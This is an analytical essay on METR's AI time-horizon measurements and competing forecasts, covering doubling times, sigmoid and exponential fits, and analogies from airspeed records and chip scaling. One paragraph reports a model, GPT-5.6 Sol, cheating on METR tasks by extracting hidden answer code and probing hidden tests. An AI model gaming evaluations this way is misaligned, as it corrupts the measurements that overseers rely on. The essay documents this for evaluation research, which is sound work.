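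Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may thus measure ability, in arbitrary units, more accurately than it measures hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth that METR's chart shows. But the hours on part of its axis are unreliable, and a straight line on it may reflect steady gains in the log-odds of success more than anything about time.

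A forecast depends on the part of the curve that nobody has measured. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. If difficulty were flat between day-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability would make horizons leap, and forecasters might mistake this for superexponential growth. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons would level off as though they had reached a ceiling, even if ability kept rising at its usual pace.

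### How much the estimates depend on the method

In March 2026, METR tested how much its horizon estimates would change under other reasonable assumptions. It had just corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most of the tests focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model and the closest to the upper end of the suite.

When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. This happened because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much shallower. A shallow curve also declines slowly on long tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to pull it down, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the short-task failures makes the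 curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
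| Private tasks only, with correction for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The single slope is arguably the best of these, because it predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative METR tried. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, because it did very well on the five research engineering problems, all of which are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

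Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When the times are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

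Most of these alternatives lower the horizons of recent models and stay within the published error bars. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. Even the drop from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is only 1.2 doublings, or less than five months of growth at one doubling every four months. But such corrections affect older models less, so they would make the recent trend less steep.

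*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) offers some reassurance about the slope. It carried the uncertainty in human times, including failed human attempts, through to the final trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset part of METR's downward corrections. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

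### The task suite of November 2026

Saturation became a problem for this method too. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite it had enlarged in January as nearly saturated and said that it needed longer tasks. Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If four people each attempted a task of one working month, the measurement would take 668 hours, and some of the four might fail. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still thought the benchmark would be difficult to extend beyond 30 hours.

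Kinniment and colleagues published METR's extension the following month, with an assessment of publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. In the old suite, expert estimates were already the noisier kind of data on how long tasks take humans, so a horizon of several hundred hours would rest on weaker measurements than one of two hours.

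The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. Current models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had no success at designing useful AI evaluations, which puts them at the floor of the scale for that task. This result shows that they lack an ability, but a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from it.

The main limit Kinniment and colleagues state, in their title, is that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting gives a reason why progress may also differ between kinds of task. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Exponential progress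 on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on the rest of a researcher's job. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam found that benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons were 33 times as long as company data implied for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which suggests that a given horizon means something different outside the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the engineers METR timed were new to each project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster, and a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. His benchmark-based estimates are also converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. The longest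 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the 16 minutes he gives for OpenAI, although this compares models from different companies.

METR's tasks also differ from real work in ways that METR acknowledges and Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. They are easy to check, involve no other agents, rarely require economical use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI's internal figures also show rapid improvement on real work.

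According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the October rates with each placed at the middle of its time range, crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. This rough calculation supports the approximate size of Naam's 16-minute figure but not its exact value, because his figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

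The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon would have grown 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon by less than a third. Three of these four values are only indicative, because they lie well below two hours, outside the range that the two success rates cover. Still, the values suggest how Naam can find both that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied and that success on longer tasks has doubled or more. Witkin notes that 50% and 80% horizons have improved at similar rates on METR's benchmark. In OpenAI's work they appear to have grown at different rates, so extending one trend will give a very different date from extending the other.

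Factors other than length also make work difficult for an agent. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company that mostly needed training runs monitored would see a much longer horizon than one that mostly needed serving code written, even if both used the same model.

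## One set of data, several forecasts

Forecasters who accept METR's time horizons can still make predictions that differ by years. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can refit the trend. From nearly the same results, some analysts expect AI models to manage month-long tasks in early 2027, while others conclude that growth passed its inflection point in June 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from when analysts start the trend and how they measure a curve's fit.

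### Where the trend starts

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon, fitted an exponential to models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and reported doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. From there, a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year is 7.4 doublings away.

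| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 26 months | 50 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months | 32 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months | 22 months |

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models reach the working month in April 2028, June 2027 or January 2027, depending on the slope. The starting level matters as much. At 131 days per doubling, models take 21 months to get there from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, but 6 months from 66 hours, the top. The slope matters more for a working year, because an error in the slope shifts later dates by more, while an error in the starting level shifts every date by the same amount.

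In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in mid-January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked like it might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, five hours would grow to about 42 by the end of the year, and if it doubled every 89 days, to about 114. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

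The middle figure hardly changed when METR corrected its modelling mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days after the correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Both 89 and 207 lie outside that interval. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope for a trend that starts in 2023. The choice of start date makes a bigger difference, and the interval doesn't account for it.

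### Whether growth sped up around 2024

The start date would hardly matter if horizons had grown at a constant rate. The early evidence of faster growth was weak. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), METR's original report noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. Picking a start date after looking at the chart is also risky, since most noisy series contain a stretch that looks steeper than the rest.

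Later models provided a fairer test, because nobody had seen their results when METR raised the possibility. In a note written nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors at METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold since publication, or one doubling every three and a half months. At the 207-day pace, they would have grown only two and a half times.

Lee is still unsure whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. His doubt is justified, but it applies only to the last few months of the series. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, they would have been under three hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval is 5.3 hours, so random error in that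 one result is unlikely to explain the whole bend.

An error shared by all the long tasks would be harder to detect. In METR's January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If every long task took half as long as METR estimates, the horizons of late-2025 models would halve, while those of mid-2024 models, which depend on short tasks, would stay the same. Over those 18 months, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 106. It would lengthen to 207 days only if the estimates were about eleven times too high.

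METR also describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. When METR introduced the new suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Any line from 2019 to 2026 therefore combines results from two suites. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and about three hours on the new one, so combining them could make the line slightly too steep.

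The Epoch Capabilities Index is a partly independent check, because it combines many other benchmarks. The essay on METR's January update notes that this index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and puts the pace since then at about 15 points a year, 90% faster than before. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% time horizon, the doubling time would have fallen from about seven and a half months to four. An oddity in METR's choice of tasks could not have caused both speedups. But the two series cover many of the same models and rely heavily on work that a program can check, so if AI companies began training harder for such work, both would rise faster.

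A single kink may not describe the data well either. The rounded horizons Lee lists and the models' release dates give a doubling time of four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, six months between GPT-4 and o1, less than four between o1 and GPT-5, and three between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Each figure rests on two noisy measurements, but the slower growth between GPT-4 and o1 suggests that part of the later acceleration may have been a recovery from a lull.

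The speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic also depends on the start and end dates of the comparison. According to Infobae, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times on the company's index, while METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

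Growth seems to have sped up since about 2024, and the evidence better supports a doubling time of around four months than one of 89 days. The essay on METR's January update accepts the acceleration but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The unit must be square minutes, since the horizons were all shorter than a few hours,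 so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

METR had also tried a sigmoid and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues object that METR discussed this alternative only informally, in an appendix, without the figures a reader would need to rule it out.

Ge and colleagues' curve implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve with the same inflection date that passes through METR's values for o1 (40 minutes) and GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes) levels off at about 3 hours 40 minutes. They don't claim that AI will stop there. Their stated aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. They also propose a more elaborate model, in which the underlying model's abilities and its reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid.

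### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The difference between 27 and 340 depends on measuring the errors in minutes, so it is less decisive than it looks. If a curve misses every model's horizon by 20%, the error for GPT-5 is 27 minutes, which adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors. The error for GPT-4, which has a four-minute horizon, is less than a minute and adds 0.64, less than a thousandth as much. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counts the same for both models.

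A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can thus miss the early models badly with almost no effect on its score. The logistic curve drawn through o1 and GPT-5 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, a fifteenth of the measured value. On METR's chart, the curve would pass almost four doublings below the GPT-4 point. But the error is less than four minutes, so it affects the score no more than a 3% error on GPT-5 would. The sigmoid's low score mostly reflects how closely it follows the last few models.

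The score of METR's exponential is equally sensitive to those models. A single error of 71 minutes would produce a mean squared error of about 340, even if the other 14 predictions were perfect. For a horizon of two and a half hours, a 71-minute error is within METR's usual error bars of a factor of two either way.

Logarithms suit these data better than minutes, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. A forecaster could use minutes to make next year's forecast depend on recent models rather than on GPT-2, but starting the trend later on a logarithmic scale gives the same emphasis. When METR did this, it found faster growth instead of a plateau. Part of the difference comes from the data, since METR's January estimates include Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models.

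Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say the comparison isn't fair because they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise a different quantity. The logistic curve also has three parameters and the exponential two, and both curves were scored on the same 15 points used to fit them. A better test would compare both curves' predictions with results from models that weren't used to fit either curve.

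### The models that came next

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the sigmoid's implied ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes. METR published this estimate before the preprint containing the sigmoid, which is dated February 9, 2026. The estimate alone was not enough to refute the curve, because its confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

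GPT-5.2 then reached about six hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling. The newer suite gives higher values, but raising the ceiling by the ratio of GPT-5's scores on the two suites would only bring it to about 4.8 hours, still just below the interval. A ceiling at that level is therefore hard to defend. A higher one remains possible. Refitting the sigmoid with the new models would give a later inflection point, as each new fit did in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic.

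In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a mock hall of fame for sigmoids that forecasters announced too early. He reproduces a chart by the pseudonymous commentator Tenobrus that compares the paper's curve with the next model released. Alexander argues that every exponential must eventually flatten, but that there is no reason for it to do so just when someone analyses it. This is a fair criticism of the fitted curve, but less fair to the paper, which he describes as predicting the likely future path even though Ge and colleagues say they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

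The later version invites such a reading, though. For ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the paper was retitled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which turned the old title's question into a statement. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and disclaims any rigorous forecast. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The fit supports that call, since a curve with a very small error on past data soon turned out to be wrong. But it doesn't support the new title, because it shows only that an exponential might end, not that it has ended.

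### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) contains a more careful comparison. Moss used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian later did, to estimate each AI model's ability on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in ability means exponential growth when measured in hours. He then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic that steepens, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

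Moss calculated how well each of the four shapes predicted results left out of the fit. The scores were so close that he considered the shapes equally good, but their forecasts are far apart. The table shows their forecasts for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Moss took the 125-year threshold as a possible requirement for the automated programmer in the forecasts of the group AI Futures.

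| Shape of the rise in ability | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
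| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's figure for the period since 2023. At that pace, a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would reach one month, which METR counts as 167 hours, around September 2027. That is a year earlier than the table's date, which fits a month of about 730 hours, so Moss probably counted calendar hours instead of working hours.

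Moss acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. They also depend on the chosen shape being right. Someone who gave all four shapes equal probability would have an interval for 125-year tasks that began in 2028 and had no upper end. The weight on the S-curve would come almost entirely from that person's prior beliefs.

The data provide some evidence about which shape is right. The power law could have described slowing growth, but the fit favoured accelerating growth. Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date was practically the same as his starting assumption, so the data contained no information about it.

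A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the straight line or a power law close to it. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and found even smaller differences in the scores. The older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve described well. He hadn't tried a line with a break in it, although he thought one matched METR's original charts better by eye than a straight line.

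How he scored the shapes also limits what can be concluded from the near-tie. Leaving out individual results tests how well a shape fills gaps among tasks and systems otherwise in the data, whereas a forecast has to go beyond the latest system. A backtest that fitted each shape without the latest AI models and then compared its predictions with their results would be closer to forecasting, but the newer series has little more than a dozen models, so the test would rest on very few points.

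### Disagreement about the 80% horizon

The choice of success rate is another source of disagreement. Moss argued that METR overstated 80% horizons by a factor of about ten. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and near 80% the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, his model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty, but about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

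METR's researcher replied that its method was closer to the random-task definition, since its success curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks alike. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to equate METR's figure with typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the random-task definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had pooled tasks with measured human times and tasks with rough estimates, and so mistook errors in the estimates for real differences in difficulty. These replies make the tenfold overstatement doubtful.

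Even so, the forecast dates change less than the horizons do. With the straight line, models reach an 80% success rate on one-month tasks in February 2029 if the tasks are of typical difficulty, and 20 months later, in October 2030, if they are picked at random. The delay is also 20 months for 125-year tasks. For 125-year tasks picked at random, the straight line and the quadratic curve give dates 44 months apart.

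### Which new results could settle the matter

METR's existing data make a ceiling of three or four hours very unlikely and give a usable range for the recent doubling time, but they don't show whether growth will continue at that rate.

Even a one-month horizon might not settle which kind of growth is under way. If a model reached it between March and October 2028, the date would fall within the 95% intervals of all three of Moss's growing shapes, though it would count heavily against his S-curve. An earlier date would count against the straight line. Longer horizons would separate the shapes better, if METR could measure them.

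Models that cheat make such measurements harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The newest models most influence whether a fitted curve bends up or down, so the way cheating is scored can change the forecast as well as the horizon.

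## Growth made of successive technologies

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can come from one process that grows steadily or from a series of methods, each of which improves quickly, flattens and is replaced by another. In the second case, a forecaster who sees one method nearing its ceiling needs to know whether a replacement is coming, which can't be learned from METR's time horizons.

### How sigmoids add up to an exponential

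Suppose a new training method multiplies AI time horizons by 16 over 16 months, along a sigmoid, and then yields nothing more. Sixteenfold growth is four doublings, so the average doubling time is four months. If another method with the same effect arrives every 16 months, horizons keep doubling every four months on average, with a slight ripple around the line. In general,

doubling time = interval between methods / log₂(gain from each method).

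The doubling time rises to eight months if new methods arrive every 32 months instead of every 16, or if they still arrive every 16 months but each one only quadruples horizons. If no method follows the current one, growth ends within 16 months, even though the chart up to that point would look the same.

Some new technologies replace the old one, as jets replaced propellers, and the best one then sets the record. Others build on existing technologies and multiply their effect. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the percentage growth rates of the multiplied components add.

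### The airspeed record

Aviation is a popular example of successive technologies. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in the airspeed record, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The table lists selected official records.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | propeller | 41 km/h | |
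| September 1913 | Deperdussin | propeller | 192 km/h | 3 years |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | propeller | 429 km/h | 9 years |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | propeller | 709 km/h | 15 years |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | propeller | 755 km/h | 50 years |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 km/h | 18 years |
| August 1955 | F-100 Super Sabre | jet | 1,323 km/h | 22 years |
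| July 1962 | Mikoyan Ye-166 | jet | 2,681 km/h | 7 years |
| July 1976 | SR-71 Blackbird | jet | 3,530 km/h | 35 years |

Propeller aircraft approached a ceiling. In 2017, the fastest piston-engined plane reached 855 km/h in level flight, only 13% faster than the Me 209 had flown 78 years earlier. Jets, meanwhile, raised the overall speed record to more than four times the Me 209's speed.

New technologies kept the record rising, but the series as a whole did not grow at a constant percentage rate. Its doubling time varied from 3 years to 50, while an exponential drawn through its endpoints has a doubling time of 11 years.

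The steepest climb in airspeed records came after the arrival of the jet engine. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous pace. In March 1956, more than a decade after the first official jet record, the Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h, a gain worth 19 years of progress. Average growth in the record rose from about 26 km/h a year to 208.

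Cars show a similar change. AI Impacts (2019) found that the land speed record was rising by about 3 km/h a year shortly before the first jet-propelled vehicle appeared, and by about 264 km/h a year afterward. Extending the earlier trend would have missed nearly all of the gain.

The SR-71's speed record has stood for 50 years. Alexander attributes this to the limits of ramjets, which use the aircraft's forward motion to compress incoming air, and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second explanation is stronger, because faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from another aircraft, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A, with an air-breathing engine, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither belongs to the SR-71's class of crewed, air-breathing aircraft, and nobody built a faster aircraft in that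 class.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is 26 doublings in 53 years, or almost exactly one every two years.

For decades, chips with more transistors also ran faster without using more power, because of Dennard scaling. A transistor's switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Shrinking every dimension by a factor of 1.4 also divides C by 1.4. If designers lower the voltage by the same factor, they can multiply the frequency by 1.4 and still halve the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip uses no more power than before.

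Dennard scaling ended when the voltage stopped falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end to 2007 and explains that designers had difficulty going below one volt and that the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. At constant voltage, the same 1.4-fold shrink with a 1.4-fold higher frequency leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so twice as many transistors produce twice as much heat.

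Clock speeds therefore stalled. They have stayed at around 4 GHz since 2005, with processors using about 100 watts, according to *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025). If clock speeds had risen 1.4-fold every two years, they would have reached 128 GHz by 2025. Transistors kept shrinking because manufacturers redesigned the gate in 2007 with new insulators such as hafnium oxide. Shape of Code reports that the shrinking has slowed since about 2014, and that the sizes in manufacturing process names no longer match any structure on the chip.

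People disagree about when Moore's law ended. A Shape of Code post suggests 2014 and mentions others who say 2010, a reader's comment on the post argues for 2005, and Intel still promotes the law. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different quantities. Clock speed stopped rising, transistor size fell more slowly, and the number of transistors per chip kept growing. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* describes the new materials and transistor structures that now sustain progress, and concludes that a transistor's size and performance are no longer simply linked. A correct forecast of transistor counts made in 2000 would still have misled anyone who used it to predict the speed of a single processor core.

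### Studies of many technologies

Management writers often describe technological change as a succession of S-curves, in which each new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis tested this pattern in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using performance data for 14 technologies in four markets. A single S-curve fit the data poorly. Performance typically rose in steps, with long flat periods between jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed.

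Sood and Tellis (2004) also used a larger sample, of 23 technologies, in a working paper called *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*. In its subtitle, they ask whether the curve is a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could be self-fulfilling if managers stop investing in a technology because they expect its progress to level off.

Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, gives some support to that idea. Drive makers could keep improving the ferrite heads that read and wrote data or switch to newer thin-film heads. Some switched early, while others improved ferrite heads well beyond the performance at which their competitors had abandoned them. Christensen concluded that the flattening of the curve was specific to individual firms rather than a sign of an industry-wide limit.

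Both studies weaken the case for treating a plateau as a permanent limit. If progress usually comes in steps, a sigmoid fitted during a flat period will set the upper limit too low. But the samples are small, and the best product on sale improves in steps partly because companies release products at intervals, even if the research behind them advances smoothly.

### The product-of-sigmoids theorem

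Ge, Bastani and Bastani apply the idea to AI in the paper in which they also fit a single sigmoid to METR's horizons. They multiply several components and prove how the product behaves when each component is a logistic curve.

Their theorem is about the product of k such curves. The curves have the same initial growth rate, and their inflection points come at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. The unit of time is how long one curve initially takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Up to time zero, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Growth then slows as one curve after another passes its inflection point. After the last inflection, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain.

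In the middle period, the product is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

The growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the slope of the exponent, k − x/α, which falls steadily from k to zero. The curve therefore bends downwards on a logarithmic chart, although Ge and colleagues' name for it, "squared exponential growth", could suggest acceleration.

Each of the three components adds 1 to the growth rate well before its inflection point, 0.5 at that point and almost nothing well after it. In the table, the inflection points are widely spaced and the initial doubling time is four months.

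| Period | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All three components growing | 3 | 4 months |
| One saturated | 2 | 6 months |
| Two saturated | 1 | 12 months |
| All saturated | 0 | no further doubling |

If the inflection points are close together, these steps merge into one gradual slowdown. The growth rate stays at 3 only if a new component starts growing each time an old one saturates. In the theorem, all components grow from the beginning, so the growth of their product can only slow down. The theorem describes how a fixed set of technologies saturates, but not how a late breakthrough could speed growth up.

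### Base models and reasoning

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data does allow for a late arrival. It has the form

horizon = c·B·(1 + g·R),

where B is the ability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning, and c and g are constants. B and R each follow a sigmoid over time. For AI models without reasoning training, R is zero and the bracket equals 1. As reasoning improves, the bracket rises towards 1 + g.

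Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved exponentially as developers used more data and larger models, then levelled off because further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning, which OpenAI's o1-preview introduced in September 2024, kept the overall trend going. In their fit, the inflection point is November 21, 2024, for base models and June 6, 2026, for reasoning.

Little data supports either date. The newest AI model in the fit dates from November 2025, more than six months before the estimated reasoning inflection, so that inflection was a forecast. The latest model that clearly lacked reasoning training is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, a month before the estimated base-model inflection. After that, the contribution of base models has to be inferred from the results of systems that also reasoned.

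The errors Ge and colleagues report don't establish that the components are sigmoids. Their two-sigmoid model has a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both components are exponential. But the exponential version could have done much better, because setting its reasoning term close to zero would turn it into a single exponential like METR's, which scores 340 on the same measure. It scored poorly because the fitting procedure maximised the likelihood of passes and failures on tasks rather than minimising errors in minutes.

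The scale may also exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Leading models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the surge that the model attributes to reasoning may have occurred because longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult.

### Models released since the fit

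Ge and colleagues' forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 3, 2026, then levels off, so results from early 2026 are little help in determining which of the two is right. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon suggests that both forecasts were too low, though its confidence interval is wide.

The model makes a sharper prediction about the period after June 2026. At the reasoning inflection, R is half its final value, so the bracket can grow by less than a factor of two from then on. B has passed its own inflection point, so it also has less than a factor of two left. Total remaining growth is therefore less than fourfold, or fewer than two doublings.

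The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on the two-sigmoid model. If five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the model allows fewer than ten more points after June 2026. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, AI models would gain ten points by February 2027. The record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, although the two-sigmoid model implies that growth should have been slowing by then. METR's November assessment also found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. These results are evidence against an inflection in June, but five months is too short to rule one out.

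Showing that the date is wrong would not refute the idea of successive components. A new fit could move the reasoning inflection later, or Ge and colleagues could add another component for whatever drove the new gains. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough, the theory is compatible with almost any amount of further growth.

### Whether another breakthrough will arrive

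Ge and colleagues accept that one can read METR's extrapolation as a forecast that breakthroughs will continue. They think that forecast is reasonable as an extrapolation, because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee of more. In their model, progress levels off unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning appears, and they leave experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

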